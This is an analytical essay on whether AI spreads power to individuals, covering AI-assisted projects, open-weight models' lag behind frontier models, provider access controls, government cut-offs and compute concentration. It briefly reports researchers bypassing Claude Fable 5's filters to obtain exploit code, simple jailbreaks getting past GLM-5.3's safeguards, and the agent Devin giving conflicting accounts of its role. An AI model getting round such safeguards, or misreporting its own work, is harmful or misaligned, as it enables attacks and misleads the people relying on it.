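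Sumner could trust the result because Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Sumner had also been working on Bun for five years. As in Kenya, what he gained from AI depended heavily on what he already knew.

He also had more access than an outsider with a subscription. Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, employed him and supplied a version of its Claude Fable 5 model that customers could not yet use. The work ran on a server rented from Amazon. At API prices, the model use would have cost about $165,000, as much as nearly 690 years of ChatGPT Plus.

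Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, doing a team's work before language models could help and without the backing of an AI company. The 2026 rewrite was far faster, but it depended on an AI company.

The cost should fall, which supports the view that AI spreads power to individuals. When customers got Claude Fable 5 in June, $165,000 was already much less than the $600,000 a year that three engineers would cost at $200,000 each. At the rates of price decline that Zhu and Roodman and Bye measured, the same job would cost between $13,000 and $99,000 a year later. Many small companies could afford that, though Anthropic's own engineers would have a better model by then.

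The RSA records of September 2026 depended even more on computing power. RSA is a widely used encryption method that is secure only as long as nobody can find the two large prime numbers that multiply to make a much larger one. The RSA challenge numbers are public, and anyone can try to factor them. The record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020, and it fell twice in 16 days.

Eric Lu of Cognition, the company that makes the AI coding agent Devin, was the first to factor the 862-bit number RSA-260. Scientific American initially reported that he had seemingly used no AI, although Devin had given conflicting accounts. kjfriedo's Slovak news item, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits AI agents and GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

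In *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that he used idle GPUs, and *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or the work one GPU would do in 30 years.

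A hobbyist with the same software and a single GPU of the kind Weis used would need three decades to do this computation. Finishing it in ten days would take about 1,100 GPUs running without a break, which would cost about $525,000 to rent at $2 an hour each. Very few people can borrow that many GPUs, whoever owned the ones Weis used. Claude could do much of the specialist programming in this project, but people would still need access to the chips.

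In all three cases, the person worked for the company that made the AI. People at AI companies are more likely to attempt such projects and publicise them, so outsiders may well have done comparable work that attracted less notice. Still, these are weak examples of AI giving power to individuals, because each person who did the work of a team had an AI company's support.

### Levelling among users and levelling between users and owners

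In the customer support experiment, AI helped the weakest agents most, so it may reduce inequality among agents. But the experiment compared users only with other users, so it does not show whether AI narrows the gap between them and the company that owns the model.

The table below uses invented numbers, in units of useful work a day, to show why this matters. In both futures, AI doubles the weaker worker's output and raises the stronger worker's by a quarter, and only the owner's gain differs.

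| | Before AI | After AI, owner gains a lot | After AI, owner gains little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker worker | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stronger worker | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Owner of the AI | 100 | 1,000 | 110 |
| Stronger worker's output compared with the weaker's | 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| Owner's output compared with the stronger worker's | 25 times | 200 times | 22 times |

A study of the two workers would correctly find, in both futures, that AI had narrowed the gap between them. It could not show whether the owner had pulled far ahead of both or had lost a little ground, which determines the relative power of users and owners.

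Output also does not show who keeps the money saved, because it rises by the same amount however the saving is divided. If 1,000 agents at a support centre each resolve 14% more issues per hour, 877 agents could handle the same number of calls. At $40,000 per agent, the employer would save about $4.9 million a year, some of which the AI company could collect by raising its price. The remaining agents might get a raise, or might find it harder to ask for one now that a beginner can do nearly as well. If several AI companies compete for the contract, most of the saving could stay with the employer or reach its customers as lower prices.

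A study of whether AI is narrowing the gap between its users and its owners would have to include the owners. It could give the same difficult projects to three groups of similarly skilled people. One group would work without AI, another would have an ordinary subscription, and the third would have whatever an AI laboratory's own staff can use, including unreleased models and as many copies as they normally run. The main result would be the laboratory group's lead over the subscribers, and repeating the study every six months would show whether that lead was growing or shrinking. The Bun rewrite gives a rough idea of what the laboratory group might do, but there is no comparable attempt by an equally skilled engineer on a $20 subscription.

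To measure relative power, some of the projects should set the groups against each other, for instance in negotiating a contract, competing for the same customers, or attacking and defending a computer system. Researchers would also need to follow wages, prices and profits for several years to see who kept the gains.

The study should then take AI away from some of the subscribers, or make them switch to another provider, and measure how much of their improvement remained. That would separate lasting gains in skills and customers from abilities that depended on their subscription. METR's experience suggests that this would be expensive, since many developers did not want to do half their work without AI even for $50 an hour. The study would also need a laboratory's cooperation, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without permission.

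## How far behind the best existing AI are the models people can use?

The best open-weight models perform about as well as the best released models did three to ten months earlier, depending on the test. Released models also trail the laboratories' unreleased ones. Outsiders can only tell the minimum lag, which was 13 days in one case and almost four months in another. Customers who pay more or pass a company's vetting also get better AI than ordinary subscribers. Published comparisons cover only released models, so they understate how far most people are from the best existing AI.

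### From index points to months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To convert a gap in points into time, for each day it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates.

Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers use a rule to decide whether one model is significantly better than another. They repeatedly draw random samples from their benchmark results and recalculate every score. If the open model beats an older model in at least 5% of the samples, they count it as having caught up.

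For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Suppose its only closed rivals were GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025) and GPT-5.2 (153.7, 11 December 2025). If catching up required a higher score, Kimi would have caught up with GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag on release would run from 18 November, or five months. Now suppose it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 8% of the samples and GPT-5.2 in 4%. Under the 5% rule, it would have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2, so the lag would run from 11 December, or a little over four months. Either way, the lag would grow by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

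Between January and late May 2026, open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 index points. The lag rises to six months if an open model has to score higher than the model it is catching up with. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress. The 5% rule favours open models, so four months is closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

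In October 2025, Epoch AI put open models' average lag since January 2023 at about three months, or 7 points. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise to four months does not show that open models are falling further behind. In 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

### Why other estimates differ

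In spring 2026, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public benchmark, and sometimes on the questions themselves. These figures come from 17 benchmarks and measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024, and the open DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later.

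The private figure may be a little too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly. It is still probably the better guide for someone with an unusual problem, since no developer will have trained a model on that problem. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

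The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run some of the most detailed tests of hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. GLM-5.2 may have lacked a particular hacking skill or been unable to stick to a long plan, but AISI could not tell which. AISI also considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

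GLM-5.2 also took part in two other comparisons. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a general index built from public benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests. The same model was between three and seven months behind:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index of public benchmarks | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
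| Short hacking exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| US government's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Simulated attack on a network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* counts back from October, when the comparison appeared. Counting from GLM-5.3's release instead would make the lag about two months shorter, which would bring it closer to AISI's 4 to 7 months.

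The choice of date affects the newest general estimate too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open model in the world on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so anyone unwilling to use a Chinese model had to accept roughly twice the lag.

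These measurements show how long open models took to match earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index three months after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. The best public model in December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Nobody can yet measure how long open models will take to reach 368, and it may be more or less than three months.

A lag in months also leaves out whether a model is good enough to be useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single set of tests gives a misleading history because every benchmark is a product of its time. It says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming that made Anthropic's fortune. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95, a difference that gives little indication that only Kimi K3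 could compete commercially.

It is unclear whether open models are catching up overall. AISI found that they lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. On the general index that yaroslavvb used, the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to about three. But on private benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Open models may have improved faster on the kinds of questions in public tests than on everything else.

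### Copying from closed models

Distillation helps open developers keep up, because they can buy a rival's answers through its API and train their own models on them. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $100,000 at $50 per million tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.1. A frontier training run costs vastly more. Developers who distill still have to pay for their own training run, but they can skip much of the trial and error the rival needed to produce good answers.

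Distillation may also help explain the results on private benchmarks. A model trained on another model's answers learns most about the kinds of questions those answers cover, so it could do well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar ones. But training directly on public tests would produce the same pattern.

Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest reason for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at its work, having developed this line of models since 2021. A lag measurement cannot separate skill from copying, because both raise the same score. The distinction matters for forecasts because a developer that relies on copying must wait for a rival to release something to copy, while a skilled one could continue alone if it had enough chips. American export rules may lengthen the lag by making those chips harder for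 Chinese companies to get.

### Models that stay inside the laboratories

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. Mathematicians could read the results but could not give the model their own problems.

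The manuscripts show that OpenAI had a model, unavailable to its customers, that was remarkably good at mathematics. They don't show how many months ahead of public models it was, because outsiders could not run it on the usual benchmarks. It might have been no better than public models at other subjects.

The delay is easier to measure for some other models, because their developers revealed them before releasing them to the public. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and the version in Epoch AI's data dates from 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Mantell and Stewart report that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public 13 days later. Google DeepMind announced its AI co-mathematician on 8 May 2026, and Epoch AI's data still listed it as unreleased at the end of that month.

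These figures are minimums, because a laboratory has to train and test a model before announcing it, and its staff can use the model in the meantime. The examples may also be unrepresentative, because companies choose which models to announce early.

The gap between the models Anthropic has and those it sells may now grow, because it has paused general release of new frontier models while smaller-scale research continues. Amodei announced the pause on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said it would last until the company's filters against misuse improve. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. That delay gives competitors time to catch up, including those that publish their weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for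 research into better AI, which slightly reduces the benefit of having it first.

### From Mythos Preview to a downloadable equivalent

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how a capability moves from a few organisations to everyone else. In March 2026, after a data leak, Fortune (2026) first reported that the model existed. Anthropic announced it in April but judged it too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software.

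Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. It gave access to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic, the model cost $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received. The company later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

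On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same model with fewer safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asks about a sensitive topic in cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. An accountant or novelist therefore got this class of AI about two months after the first partners, but a security researcher without Anthropic's approval still couldn't use it for sensitive cybersecurity questions.

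Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It too gave access only to selected security partners at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that two weeks later Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the model for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived.

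*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports similar results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known bug in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had already warned that such models would spread, so an outside comparison is useful. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index puts the two models further apart, with GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165. GLM-5.3 is best described as close to Mythos Preview at building attacks and somewhat behind it in cybersecurity as a whole.

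Kimi K3.1 Pro was a fuller match for Claude Mythos 5. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use this level of AI | Time since the first partners |
|---|---|---|
| April | Organisations that Anthropic selected | None |
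| 9 June | Paying customers, except for sensitive cybersecurity questions (Fable 5) | About 2 months |
| Late August | Anyone with the hardware, for building attacks (GLM-5.3) | 4 to 5 months |
| 4 November | Anyone with the hardware, at the level of Mythos 5 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 7 months |

The capability therefore took about two months to get from selected partners to the public. A rough open-weight equivalent for hacking came two and a half months after the public release, and one that matched Mythos 5 came five months after it. For some users, the open-weight release mattered more, because Anthropic could keep its safeguards on Fable 5, while Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

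GLM-5.3 came within 5 points of Mythos Preview on the cybersecurity index. But by October, the best closed models on sale, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171, 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3.

### What money and vetting buy

Vetting now keeps more people away from the least restricted models than price does. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. Fable 5.1, which anyone could buy, cost $10 and $50, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is cheaper, but only approved cybersecurity and life science users can get it.

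Price matters more among the models on general sale. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 at launch, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that it was available through paid plans, with possible extra charges after 23 June. Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family give a rough estimate of how much less capable a cheaper model is. The last column converts points into time at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year.

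| Version | Score | Compared with standard GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 1.4 months ahead |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 148.7 | 6 months behind |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 146.2 | 8 months behind |

OpenAI released the mini version 12 days after the standard one, but someone who used only the mini version was about as far behind as someone who used a good open-weight model. The most expensive version's small lead over the standard one is well within the uncertainty of the scores. On this evidence, a household that can afford a standard frontier model is not far behind a rich buyer in the quality of each answer.

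A rich buyer can still get many more answers. In AISI's tests, one attempt at a simulated network attack could use 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, more than four months of a $20 monthly subscription. Open models reduce this advantage, because the same number of tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models.

People who want to run a model on their own computer face a further delay. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

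### Adding the lags together

In early December 2026, a user of Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public model on Raschka's index. If the best model inside a laboratory was another two to four months ahead, as Mythos Preview and o3 were, the user was five to seven months behind the best AI in existence. Replacing the three months with the private-benchmark figure of 8 to 10 months gives a total of 10 to 14 months. These totals are rough, and the two to four months for unreleased models is a minimum. The power this lead gives a laboratory depends on how fast AI is improving, since a laboratory can gain far more in six months when progress is rapid.

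The published lag can shrink while open models stay just as far behind the best AI. Suppose open models are three months behind public ones, which are two months behind those inside the laboratories. The laboratories then release nothing for three months, while they and the open developers keep improving at the same pace. Open models catch up with the public frontier, so the published lag falls from three months to zero. They are still five months behind the best AI, but people who can test only released models can no longer detect any of that gap.

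## Who can restrict or withdraw access?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw access within hours, and a government can order the company to do so. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but running one takes chips, and a few companies own most of those.

### What happens to an API request

Suppose a shop answers questions on its website by sending them to a model through an API. The model's provider can refuse, degrade or observe each request at several points.

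| Point | What happens | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The shop gives its name, country and payment details | Refuse the customer; observe who it is |
| Terms | The shop agrees to rules about how it may use the model | Refuse some uses, and close the account if the shop breaks the rules |
| Key | The shop's software sends a secret code that identifies its account | Refuse all requests by cancelling the code; observe which account sent what |
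| Rate limit | The provider counts the shop's requests and tokens | Refuse or slow down requests above the limit |
| Filters | Smaller AI systems check the question and the answer | Refuse, or degrade by passing the question to a weaker model |
| Model | The model writes an answer | Refuse or degrade, if the provider trained it to hold back on the topic |
| Log | The provider stores the question and answer | Observe |
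| Retirement | The provider switches off that version of the model | Refuse everyone who relied on it |

Most of these controls have ordinary business uses. Checking payment details helps prevent fraud, and a rate limit stops one customer from slowing the service for others. But a provider could use the same controls to exclude a competitor or a critic. The shop can also lose out even if nobody objects to what it does. If the provider retires the model version that the shop spent months testing for its help desk, the shop has to start again with another.

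*Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that automated filters check every request to Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers and the user sees a notice. API customers have to set up this switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the usual success code with a note that the model stopped. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests even when the customer gets no answer.

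The filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That average understates the effect on people who work entirely in a restricted field. Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development because the filters catch so many of those requests.

The filters also cover a narrow set of tasks in building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. A customer who asks for help with these tasks gets Claude Opus 5 instead. Few people will notice, but a customer would need to do these tasks to become Anthropic's rival.

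Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from customers who buy access through another company's cloud. It says it uses this data only for safety, does not train models on it, and deletes it after that period in almost all cases.

Some restrictions are harder to see. Tech Jacks Solutions, a minor source citing press reports, describes filters that made Fable 5's answers to certain developers' questions worse without the developers' knowledge. By 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic had admitted making the "wrong tradeoff" and replaced the filters with a visible switch to a weaker model. Customers who don't know their answers have been made worse have no reason to try another provider, as they could after a refusal. Sending the same test questions every week would reveal some changes, but only on the topics tested.

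### Customers and countries that lost access

Providers have cut off customers for commercial and political reasons. WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reported that Anthropic had ended OpenAI's API access. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. A month later, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate.

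A much larger cut-off came on 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

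Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. If Anthropic was right, the order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people while other models still had the ability that had caused the alarm.

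Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models for testing, and a share of its computing power for government research.

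In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks could make another order easier to give. In June, Americans lost the models too, so the government had an incentive to settle quickly. If providers could tell Americans from foreigners, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting American voters.

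### Why compute matters as well as the model

If two parties have the same model, the one that can run far more copies has more power. Suppose each side in a lawsuit has to search a million documents, and one copy of the model reads 50 an hour. A litigant who can afford one copy needs 20,000 hours, or more than two years, while a litigant with 1,000 copies needs 20 hours.

More copies also help with a single hard problem, as long as somebody can check the answers. GLM-5.3 built a working attack on a Chrome bug in about 12% of its attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 12% for someone who can afford one attempt to 92% for someone who can afford 20. Some work cannot be split up this way because each step depends on the one before, so the advantage goes to whoever has the fastest chips.

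Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data don't cover every chip, but Stead and Hobbs's figure of over two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone still looks too high, since it would leave less than 5% for Meta and Oracle combined. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

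Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) finds that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. In 2025, Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google, which also develop their own models. The laboratories therefore control the chips they use only as far as their contracts allow.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading laboratory used at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

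| Laboratory | Compute in H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, while Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by then. So other organisations still used most of the world's AI compute, for purposes such as recommending adverts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* warns that the leading laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

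### How much compute one user gets

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve about a billion users. About 870,000 chips served those users, or one chip for every 1,150 users. That gives each user about 75 seconds of one chip's time a day, or 54 to 94 seconds using the lower and upper estimates of OpenAI's compute.

Seventy-five seconds is more than it sounds, because a chip can work on many people's requests at once. It is also an average. Businesses running AI agents use far more, so someone who asks a few questions on a free account uses much less.

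The other half of OpenAI's compute was as large as the combined share of a billion users. If 2,000 researchers (a number invented for illustration) divided it equally, each would have about 436 chips, or 500,000 times as much compute as a user.

Each user can get more compute while the gap between users and researchers widens. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its compute also tripled, users and researchers still got half each, and the number of users grew to 1.2 billion, each user would get about 188 seconds a day, two and a half times as much as before. Each of the same 2,000 researchers would get three times as much as before, or 600,000 times a user's share.

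OpenAI decides how to divide its chips, and users have no say. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. But when Amazon or Microsoft runs a laboratory's model for its own cloud customers, the laboratory may not be able to take those chips back for research.

A shortage of chips can restrict access even when nobody wants to keep users out. Mantell and Stewart report estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Providers then have to raise prices, limit use or take chips away from research. Anthropic planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 until it had enough capacity. When the model returned in July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week before paying extra.

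### What governments can do

Governments can act against a provider, its research, or the supply of chips. In 2026 the US government did at least two of these.

The US government acted against Anthropic in a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, so the military had to stop using Claude and defence contractors could no longer use it in government work.

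The Pentagon made two such designations under different laws, and the courts have treated them differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California blocked one in August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government then argued that this ruling did not affect the second, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

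On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind the designation concerns the risk that somebody may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. The majority found this risk because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation that was already under way. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

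Every provider has the same power over its API customers that the court treated as a security risk. The Pentagon could respond by banning Claude from its supply chain, but a shop that dislikes its provider's rules can only stop using the service. The case also shows that a provider's control can limit what a government does with AI, at least until the government finds another supplier.

There are conflicting accounts of the government's influence on research. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every laboratory agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says that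 by 8 December the NSA was disputing such reports.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause. They said that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the public faced no immediate threat. The companies had told the government and consulted it closely about what to publish and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Customers will therefore get less help in this field even if the NSA never asked for a pause.

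VandeHei claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government has handled the cryptography problem well. He does not name the models or his sources. If he is right, the order against Fable 5 was unusual mainly because the public found out about it.

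The government's third method was to restrict chips. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence to go to data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by companies based there. The rule took effect on 19 November.

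It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying companies based in the United States. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier to build a data centre in Malaysia than a Malaysian company would. Although the rule is aimed at China, it could give American companies an even larger share of the world's compute.

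The rule could affect people far from China, because many of them use Chinese open-weight models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best public model when it came out. If every Moonshot release started two months behind, its users would be an average of five months behind with a release every six months, and eight months behind with a release every year. This assumption is optimistic, since a company with fewer chips might also release weaker models. But users could switch to another developer's open model while they wait, and the US government may grant some licences.

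### How far switching helps

People who think AI spreads power can reasonably reply that users can switch models. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, its users could still turn to GPT-5.5, Kimi or Anthropic's older models. A provider that treats customers badly also risks losing them permanently, which discourages it from cutting them off without a strong reason.

Switching to another provider works best when only one company has withdrawn access, and much less well when they all impose the same limits. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would initially reserve the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. A security researcher whom Anthropic turned away could easily be turned away by OpenAI too, and since the joint statement,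 so could a cryptographer. Anthropic also wants the government to apply its rules equally to all frontier developers, which would be fairer to the companies but leave users with fewer alternatives.

Running an open-weight model avoids almost every control in the table of API requests. The user needs no account or key, nobody else keeps a log, and nobody else can retire the model. Whoever runs it can also remove many of its restrictions. The drawbacks are a longer lag and, for the largest models, expensive hardware.

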